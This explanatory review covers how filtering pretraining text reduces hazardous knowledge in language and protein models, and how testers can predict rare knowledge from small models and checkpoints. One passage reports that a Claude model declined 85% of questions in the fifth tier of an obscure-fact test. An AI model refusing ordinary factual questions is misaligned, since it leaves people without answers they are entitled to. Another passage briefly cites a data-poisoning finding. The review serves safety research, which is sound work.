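Several large developers said in 2025 that they filter their pretraining text for safety. OpenAI wrote in the documentation for its downloadable gpt-oss models that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, Meta and Anthropic had also mentioned filtering, but no company explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured the effect. Chen and colleagues describe their experiment in more detail, but they don't say whether Anthropic used the filter for any model it released.

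Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for O'Brien and colleagues' study, told Fortune that companies keep pretraining details private for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns. She thought they could easily run such experiments, but added, "who knows if they do it".

Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they leave out. Maiwald and colleagues report that the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Its developers found that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins. Biological databases already label sequences by organism, so defining what to exclude is much easier than it is for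 web pages.

For language models, test scores can't make up for the missing details. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares gpt-oss-120b with three other open models on tests that include WMDP's biology questions. This comparison can't show what OpenAI's filter did, because the models differ in many other ways and Meta had also mentioned filtering for one of the three, Llama 4. Models can also gain points on the full test by guessing, and gpt-oss-120b could reason at length before it answered. OpenAI may also have aimed its filter at more dangerous material than WMDP covers. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have to compare the model with one trained in the same way on unfiltered text.

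## How the delay from filtering grows with model size

Researchers who train filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes find that filtering delays learning more in larger models. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford report the largest effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous subjects because models this small learn too little about those subjects for a test to show any difference. They also tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is closely related to medicine.

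### Three ways to remove medical text

The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Rathi and Radford chose it because even their largest model did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. A small language model, used as a classifier, labelled the medical text, and they compared three ways of using its labels:

- Document filtering drops every document that the classifier labels as medical.
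- Token masking leaves medical tokens in place but ignores the model's loss on them. The model reads these words but gets no practice in predicting them.
- Token removal also ignores the loss, and replaces each medical token with a marker so that the model never reads it.

The classifiers found at least one medical token in about 77% of documents but labelled only 18% of documents as medical, and only about half the tokens in those were medical. Document filtering therefore leaves many medical fragments in the training data and removes a lot of harmless text. In tests with 521-million-parameter models, token filtering could raise the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, with less harm to performance on biology.

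At the largest size, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did about as well as the unfiltered model on subjects far from medicine. An AI judge rated the unfiltered model's answers to open medical questions correct 10 to 20 times as often as the token-filtered models' answers. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

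### Effective compute slowdown

To express the effect as a single number, Rathi and Radford trained a series of unfiltered models of different sizes and plotted their loss on medical text against the compute each had used. For a filtered model that used compute *C*(filtered), they looked up *C*(unfiltered), the compute at which the unfiltered series reaches the same loss. Then:

effective compute slowdown = *C*(filtered) ÷ *C*(unfiltered)

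For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If every model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so:

size of the matching unfiltered model = size of the filtered model ÷ √slowdown

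| Filter on a 1.8-billion-parameter model | Slowdown | Matching unfiltered model | Its training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 30 | 330 million parameters | 6.6 billion tokens |
| Token removal | 7,000 | 22 million parameters | 430 million tokens |

The filtered models trained on about 36 billion tokens. A model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly one eightieth as many parameters.

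The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the figure of 30. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, so the 22-million-parameter match lies outside the measured range. The slowdown of 7,000 comes from extending the unfiltered line down to about an eighth of the smallest model's compute.

The slowdown grows with size because medical loss falls more slowly in the filtered models as compute increases. Suppose that loss is proportional to *C*^(−α) without filtering and to *C*^(−β) with it, where β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal gives

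slowdown = *k* × *C*^(1 − β/α)

where *k* is a constant. If β were half of α, a model with ten times as many parameters, and so a hundred times the compute, would have ten times the slowdown. If the two exponents were equal, the slowdown would be the same at every size.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. In larger models, more of the improvement comes from learning about the subject itself, and a filtered model misses that part.

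### Why this is not a delay within one run

The slowdown is calculated by comparing separate training runs, and the matching 22-million-parameter model has finished its own training. Measuring a delay within one run would mean comparing a filtered model with an earlier checkpoint of an unfiltered model of the same size.

If 7,000 were a delay within one run, the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model would have matched the filtered one after about 5 million tokens, or 16 training steps. That is implausible, because the models that Chang, Tu and Bergen tracked were still far from producing sentences after 100 steps.

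A better guess starts from the 430 million tokens that the small matching model needed, which is 1/84 of the large model's training text. Larger models usually learn more from each token, so an unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model would probably reach the same loss with fewer than 430 million. The delay in training tokens between filtered and unfiltered models of that size would then be more than 84-fold, but well below 7,000-fold.

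The slowdown also doesn't measure how much further training the filtered model would need to catch up. That multiple would probably be even larger, because the filtered model's medical loss falls more slowly.

The slowdown is also measured in loss, not recall of facts. Both kinds of token filtering affect the loss directly because the model is never trained to give medical words a high probability. It would predict those words badly even if it had learned some of the facts. For this reason, Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on questions. The results show that medical knowledge was largely missing, but they don't show when an unfiltered model would have learned any particular fact.

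Roland and colleagues score a model by how much of the unfiltered model's training it takes to reach the same performance, which is closer to a delay within one run. They tested two methods that closely track filtering. With these methods, 200-million-parameter models predicted the removed subjects as well as the unfiltered model did after 61% to 69% of its training, a delay of only about 1.5-fold.

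This is much smaller partly because their test includes the ordinary words in technical papers, while Rathi and Radford removed tokens unrelated to medicine from theirs. In both studies, the gap widens with model size, but because the tests differ, the numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Filtered protein models at five sizes

In both of these studies, larger models also trained on more text, so the growth in delay could come from either size or data. Maiwald and colleagues separated the two in an October 2026 study of protein models by training models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters for the same number of tokens, about 315 billion each.

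The effect of leaving out viral proteins still grew with each increase in model size, while the filtered models' predictions of other proteins hardly changed. On a second test, predicting the effects of mutations, the unfiltered model improved considerably between the smallest and largest sizes. The filtered model improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. The 36% figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%.

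At the two largest sizes, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models also widened during training and was still growing when training ended. This is some of the best evidence on timing within a run. If filtering only delayed the same learning by a fixed amount, the filtered model should eventually have started to catch up as the unfiltered one levelled off. But the runs were less than a third as long as those of the original models with this design, and the team trained each version only once.

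Broader filters had a larger effect, but the effect grew much more slowly than the number of proteins removed. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing 42 times as many proteins made the effect on viral proteins only 1.6 times as large. Much of a filter's effect may therefore come from a small part of what it removes, as the results from O'Brien and colleagues' extra-weak filter also suggested.

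### Filtering late and restoring text late

Rathi and Radford tested whether a developer could save effort by filtering only the later part of the training text. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters and turned on token masking at different points in training. Waiting until 40% of the run was over made filtering about ten times less effective than filtering from the start. The models had evidently learned a lot of medicine by then and kept much of it.

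Rathi and Radford infer that a developer could also do the reverse: train a filtered model for general use, then teach a copy the removed material for approved users without starting again. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the medical text came first and the filtering second. The result has two possible explanations, which lead to opposite predictions:

- A model may be able to learn most of a subject from a modest amount of text at any stage. Restoring the text late would then work well.
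- Early text may have a special influence, for example because the model is still forming its basic machinery. Restoring the text late would then work less well.

Roland and colleagues first trained 800-million-parameter models without four specialized subjects, then continued training copies, each on one of those subjects mixed with ordinary text. The copies predicted text on their subjects about as well as models that had trained on them throughout. This supports the first explanation, at least for subjects that make up about 1% of the training text. The team warns that the results may differ when the share is larger or the model trains on the text more than once.

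These experiments tested prediction, not recall of rare facts. In a short final stage, the model sees each fact only a few times unless the developer repeats or rewords the documents. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that raising the learning rate for this stage could damage what the model already knows.

### What imperfect labels let through

The first few labelling errors do the most damage. Rathi and Radford showed this by randomly swapping some of the classifier's medical and non-medical labels before training. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens. If they swapped a share *r* of its labels, the error rate became

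error rate = 0.11 + 0.78*r*

so swapping one label in ten raised it from 11% to about 19%. The slowdown fell steeply as errors increased from this starting point, then levelled off.

The count rule gives a reason for this shape. Exposures to a fact double when the share of its documents that the filter misses rises from 1% to 2%, but hardly change when that share rises from 40% to 41%.

A developer with a poor classifier can catch more medical text by removing anything that looks even slightly medical, but this also discards more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this made the models worse overall, though larger models came closer to the best available tradeoff between predicting medical text poorly and predicting other text well. They expect that large enough models could learn the other subjects from whatever text remains, but they tested this only up to 521 million parameters.

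Precise training labels for the classifier seem to matter less. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents produced only slightly worse filters than those trained on labels for single tokens. This is encouraging for hazardous subjects, where experts may be able to judge a document but not every word in it.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates more labelling errors. The model trains on all the text, but a small set of its parameters is reserved for the unwanted subject. Training then works as follows:

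- Text with an unwanted-subject label changes only the reserved parameters.
- Text that is clearly about something else passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Text with an uncertain label can change every parameter.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently, which should remove the subject and leave the rest.

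The method works even when much of the unwanted text has no label, because the reserved parameters become the part of the model that handles the subject. Unlabelled text on the subject then mostly changes those parameters too. The team measured how much escapes into the rest of the model:

leakage = tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled tokens on the subject

In the English and Spanish experiment, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these models is very small.

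For the 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, the team compared each method with a series of unfiltered models, much as Rathi and Radford did. They report the share of compute that an unfiltered model could save while matching the loss. Converted to slowdowns, their results are:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
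| Filter out biology | 20 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 25 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Confine biology and remove it | 100 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

A value below 1 means the model did better than the unfiltered model, since it spent more of its training on those subjects. Confinement removed the most biology and did less damage to related subjects than the broader filter. The value of 100 is very rough because it comes from a reported saving of 99%. A saving of 98.5% would give 67.

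Shilov and colleagues hoped that one training run could produce both a full model and a safe one. But the version that worked best for removal was poor at biology even before they removed anything, with a slowdown of about 7. A looser version reduced that slowdown to 1.4, though its slowdown after removal was only about 8. A developer therefore has to choose between a more capable full model and more thorough removal.

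Roland and colleagues use a similar method, in which each subject has its own add-on module. When half of the training text had no labels, the model with the modules removed predicted the unwanted subjects as well as the unfiltered model did after 60% of its training, compared with the 85% mentioned earlier for filtering. Two groups have therefore found that confinement works better than filtering when labels are missing.

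### How a model can infer what the filter removed

Even a filter that catches every document about a technical subject may leave enough for a model to work out some of it, because documents about other things contain fragments of the subject. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could be prompted to show some basic French. It was trained on documents selected to be in English, but some of them contained short French phrases.

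A model could also recover a filtered fact by combining others. Suppose a filter removes every document that states when the footbridge from the earlier examples opened. One remaining document says that the bridge opened in the same year as the town's railway station, and another says that the station opened in 1931. A model that can link the two could work out the bridge's opening year without having read it. Small models are poor at linking facts like this, so larger ones may recover more filtered facts.

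A model can also use general principles to infer facts it hasn't read. If it has learned chemistry, it can guess how an unfamiliar compound behaves, but it can't guess the year a footbridge opened. It should therefore be able to infer predictable knowledge more easily than arbitrary details, which it has to learn from text.

Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal states of models trained on data filtered to remove medical content. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as they did with an unfiltered model, and the difference shrank as the models grew. In small models, however, token filtering made it much harder for the classifiers to tell neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could apparently recognize medical text without knowing much about medicine.

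*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger result for Evo 2, the DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. Evo 2 made poor predictions about these viruses, but its internal states still held signals related to them that were about as informative as those in a model trained without filtering.

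This is good evidence that a filtered model can answer poorly and still contain useful information, but weaker evidence that the model had worked out the removed facts. Wei and colleagues read the signals by fitting a simple formula to examples with known answers, so some of the information came from those examples. The signals may also reflect general biology that applies to other organisms as well as viruses.

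The evidence from protein models is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training on permitted, non-viral data recovered part of the ability that filtering had removed, though an unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead. But when they removed only some groups of viruses, the loss of ability was mostly limited to those groups, which suggests that the models could not easily infer one group from another.

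### Where the studies disagree about larger models

Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all find that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. But Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models make filtering harder. They cite research in which the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and their training sets grew. A filter that misses 1% of relevant documents lets through 1,000 out of 100,000, but 10,000 out of a million. To give the same protection, the filter would have to become more accurate as the training set grows.

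Both views can be right, because the slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, and it can grow even while the filtered model learns more. Suppose again that β is half of α, and that a developer moves from 1.8 billion to 18 billion parameters. With token removal, the slowdown rises from 7,000 to 70,000, but the unfiltered model that matches the filtered one also grows, from 22 million parameters to 68 million. With document filtering, the matching unfiltered model grows from 330 million parameters to about 1 billion.

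The size of the matching model is a better indicator than the slowdown of whether a model has reached a fixed level of hazardous knowledge. By that measure, a larger filtered model could be more dangerous than a smaller one even though filtering set it back further.

The trend might also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that sufficiently capable models could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from examples that someone supplies later. These comparisons across sizes include language models of up to only 5 billion parameters, so they can't rule this out for the leading models.

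The studies' results also conflict on relearning. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones. In the protein models, that share grew with size. Part of the conflict may come from how each team set the length of pretraining. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the same amount of further training counted as a smaller share. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount of data. Their larger models learned more from each step of further training, but they started so much further behind that they needed more steps in total.

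## Predicting rare knowledge from small models and early checkpoints

Before training finishes, a tester may have to predict what the final model will know. The developer may have only an early checkpoint or a few small trial models, which may score near chance on rare facts. But the tester usually knows how large the final model will be and can estimate how much people have written about a subject.

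### A formula for model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combine these two quantities in one formula. They asked 38 finished models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automatic checker compared each reference with library records, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Scores run from 0 for a fabricated reference to 1 for an accurate and relevant one. Smith co-founded the company that makes the checker, but the other authors tested it against human reviewers and found that it never accepted a fabricated reference.

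The team had no access to the models' training text. As a substitute for topic frequency, they counted the works in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications, whose title or abstract matched each topic. The counts ranged from 32 to 8.6 million. They then fitted this formula to 16 models that use all their parameters for every token:

score = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 · log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the curve for token learning, *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of works. The idea behind the formula is that a model stores more facts than it can keep fully separate, so they interfere with each other. The model recalls a fact if its signal is stronger than the interference. More training text strengthens the signal, and more parameters weaken the interference. The paper offers this argument as motivation for the formula, not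 as a proof.

For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, so the predicted score is 0.81. The table compares this topic with the rarest one, preventing school dropout in rural areas.

| Parameters | Climate change, 1.2 million works | Rural school dropout, 32 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
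| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it was not among the 16 models. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. To score 0.90 on the rare topic, a model would need about 33 trillion parameters according to the published coefficients. (The paper says about 50 trillion.)

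The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. For example, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05 without reasoning first. The smallest models also filled in templates instead of recalling real works. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book with different years.

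A count of published works is also a poor substitute for document frequency, because a topic with a thousand times as many papers has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each. The models could choose which works to name, and probably chose famous ones. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. These citation counts are better evidence than the topic counts that larger models recall rarer items.

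For a tester, the formula has two more serious gaps. It has no term for the amount of training, so it can't predict when a model will learn a fact. It also makes the same prediction whether or not the training data was filtered, because filtering doesn't change the number of published works.

### How much knowledge fits in a model

Model size matters partly because each parameter can store only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li measured this limit using invented biographies. They calculated how many bits it would take to write down everything a model had learned, then divided by the number of parameters. Models of many sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter.

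At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Specifying one year out of 500 takes about 9 bits, so the model could store roughly 1.5 billion opening dates, not counting the names that go with them.

Models use their capacity less efficiently when storing rare facts. The models reached 2 bits per parameter only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100. When seven eighths of the training tokens were useless text, the amount stored fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures per fact, but by a factor of only 1.3 with 1,000. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to about twofold, apparently because the model learned which text was worth storing. A rare fact in a consistently informative source may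 therefore be easier to learn than one scattered across ordinary web pages.

The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on the method. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter in models trained on random data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for its own models trained on random labels. These figures estimate the most a model can know in total, but a tester can't use them to work out which facts it will store.

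### How far into the long tail larger models reach

If a model's stored knowledge depends on its size, a test of obscure facts should show roughly how large the model is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses this idea to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, on subjects such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. The answers are meant to be impossible to work out by reasoning.

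Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the average score by about 16 percentage points. The gain was 7 points on the easiest tier of questions, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the seventh. Small models already answered most of the easiest questions correctly, while the best models answered only 22% to 28% of the hardest correctly. Scores on very rare facts that stay flat across several small models are therefore weak evidence that a much larger model won't have learned those facts.

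Some of this pattern is built in, because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them. The link between model size and overall score is better supported. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) confirmed it in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* after removing 131 faulty or ambiguous questions and correcting the scoring. The size estimates for closed models were much less stable, and the same two changes reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li accepted the criticism, and the revised paper gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion.

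A low score may also reflect refusals to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, compared with 73% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier model declined 15%. This problem should be smaller for pretraining checkpoints, because developers usually haven't yet trained them to refuse.

Gu and colleagues measured how often a fact must appear in training data for models of different sizes to learn it. They mixed 10,000 invented biographies into web text, some far more often than others, and found the frequency below which each model recalled less than 80% of the facts. This threshold fell slightly faster than model size rose, so a model with ten times as many parameters could learn facts about 14 times rarer. If real facts behaved the same way, a fact that must appear in 500 documents for a small model to learn it would have to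 appear in about 35 for a model ten times larger.

Accuracy on one set of rare facts is hard to extrapolate from small trial models because it can stay near zero and then jump above 60% once the model is large enough. The lowest frequency at which each model recalls facts changes more smoothly, so testers may get better predictions by measuring that frequency at several model sizes and extending the trend.

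### Predicting which passages a model will memorize

Older research tries to predict whether a model will memorize a particular passage word for word. This is similar to predicting whether it will learn a fact, but not the same. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same public text in the same order. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

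They then checked how well smaller models and earlier checkpoints predicted what the finished 12-billion-parameter model had memorized:

| Model used for the prediction | Memorized passages it missed |
|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, finished | 80% |
| 1 billion parameters, finished | 49% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, finished | 20% |
| 12 billion parameters, 16% of the way through training | 50% |
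| 12 billion parameters, 58% of the way through | 29% |
| 12 billion parameters, 86% of the way through | 8% |

Positive results were much more reliable. When one of these models had memorized a passage, the final model had also memorized it in 88% to 96% of cases. A tester who finds knowledge early can therefore expect the final model to have it, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the final model will lack it.

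Early checkpoints may be even worse predictors for rare facts than the table suggests. The checkpoint comparison used only passages from the first 16% of the training text, so every checkpoint had already trained on them. But when a tester looks for a rare fact, the checkpoint may not yet have trained on any document stating it.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that intermediate checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller finished models. The 2023 results don't show this at equal compute. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as the first 58% of the larger model's training run, but the smaller model missed fewer passages than the larger model's checkpoint at about that stage.

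*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) suggests that much earlier prediction is possible. It compares passages that the Pythia models eventually memorized with similar ones that they didn't. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average losses on the two groups separated within the first 1% of training, even for memorized passages that appear no more than five times in the training text.

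The early separation probably arose because the passages that the model later memorized were easier to predict from other text to begin with. An arbitrary fact, such as the opening year of a footbridge, would give no such early sign. The separation probably doesn't show that the model had already stored the rare passages, because a passage that appears five times in the whole run has at most about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1%. The study was also small, with 32 passages in each of four groups.

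Eichin and colleagues measured whether training on a passage would change the model's parameters in a direction that helps predict that passage. Their predictions were better with this measure than with the loss alone, especially early in training and in larger models. Nobody seems to have tested the method on rare facts that appear in varied wording.

### Reasoning scores as an early warning

A tester might run an easier test at every checkpoint and wait until the score reaches a certain level before running a full evaluation of hazardous knowledge. Reasoning tests are an obvious choice because developers already run them throughout training.

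A reasoning test would provide timely warning if the model learned to reason before it learned the hazardous facts. That order is plausible for simple reasoning and facts stated in a few dozen documents, as discussed earlier. But nearly every large model passes a simple reasoning test, often trillions of tokens before it learns such facts, so a pass would hardly help the tester decide when to check for them. A model might pass a harder test only after learning the facts, since the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 made much of its progress in mathematics only during annealing.

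A burst of technical papers late in training could also teach a model rare facts without changing its reasoning score, so the test would miss this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering barely changes general scores, so the test would raise a false alarm for a well-filtered model. That alarm would still be somewhat useful, because a model that reasons well can use hazardous text that someone supplies.

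Li provides evidence that reasoning can also improve from model to model without a similar gain in stored facts. Among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points per month of release date, while scores on the obscure facts barely changed. This year's models would therefore reach a warning level set from last year's benchmark scores earlier, even if they learned rare facts no sooner.

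### Easier facts from the same field as an early warning

Easier facts from the same field are a more promising predictor of rare knowledge, because the model learns them from similar documents. Suppose a model trains on 6 trillion tokens and needs 20 exposures to learn any fact. An easier fact appears in 300 documents and a rare one in 30. If the documents are spread evenly and each counts as one exposure, the model learns the easier fact after about 0.4 trillion tokens and the rare one after about 4 trillion.

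In the second case below, the main stage contains 10 documents about the easier fact and 1 about the rare one. The last 100 billion tokens add 40 more about the easier fact and 25 more about the rare one. In the third case, the text is spread evenly, but a filter removes 27 of the 30 documents that state the rare fact.

| Training text | Easier fact learned | Rare fact learned | Time between them |
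|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 400 billion tokens | 4 trillion tokens | 3.6 trillion tokens |
| Late burst | 5.925 trillion | 5.976 trillion | about 50 billion |
| Rare fact filtered | 400 billion | Never | False alarm |

If there is a late burst, a tester who checks the model every 100 billion tokens would find both facts in the same test. Testing more often whenever the mix of text changes would help, but the warning would still come very late.

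If the filter were broad enough to remove the documents about the easier fact too, the model would not learn that fact, and the test would correctly raise no alarm. A narrow filter can remove much of the specialized knowledge and leave most general knowledge in place, as O'Brien and colleagues' extra-weak filter did.

The easier facts also have to be of a similar kind. Li found that models got the names of prominent institutions and places right 73% of the time but their founding years only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Many documents mention a well-known bridge without giving the year it opened. A model may likewise learn the main substances and methods in a technical field long before it learns a particular measurement.

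A tester could learn more from questions sorted by how many documents state the answer than from a single set of easy ones. In the evenly spread example, after 1.5 trillion tokens the model would know facts stated in at least 80 documents, after 3 trillion those in at least 40, and by the end those in at least 20. The tester could use this trend to predict when the model would learn the hazardous facts, but the forecast would fail if the training text changed later in the run.

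### What a tester needs to know about the training text

To tell which of these cases applies, a tester needs to know:

- roughly how many documents state facts like the hazardous ones, including repeats and rewritten versions
- when those documents appear, and especially what the annealing phase contains
- what share of the relevant documents the filter catches in real training text.

Few developers publish all of this. The Pythia and Olmo 3 models are exceptions, because outside researchers can examine their training text. Broad summaries of training data are less useful. Gu and colleagues note that more than 95% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens came from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia, but these shares don't show how often any particular fact appears.

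Outsiders often don't even know how many parameters the leading closed models have, and developers have said little about what their filters remove. So when a model scores high on easier facts, an outside tester usually can't tell whether it is close to learning the hazardous ones or the filter has removed them from its training data.

A developer could give testers document counts for each field and stage of training without publishing the text. It could also train a smaller model with the sensitive passages placed early, as Biderman and colleagues suggest, to test sooner whether the model memorizes them. They based this on evidence that a passage's position in training didn't affect whether Pythia memorized it. Later experiments such as *Hubble* found that models can forget passages seen early in training, so a negative result wouldn't rule out the final model learning them.
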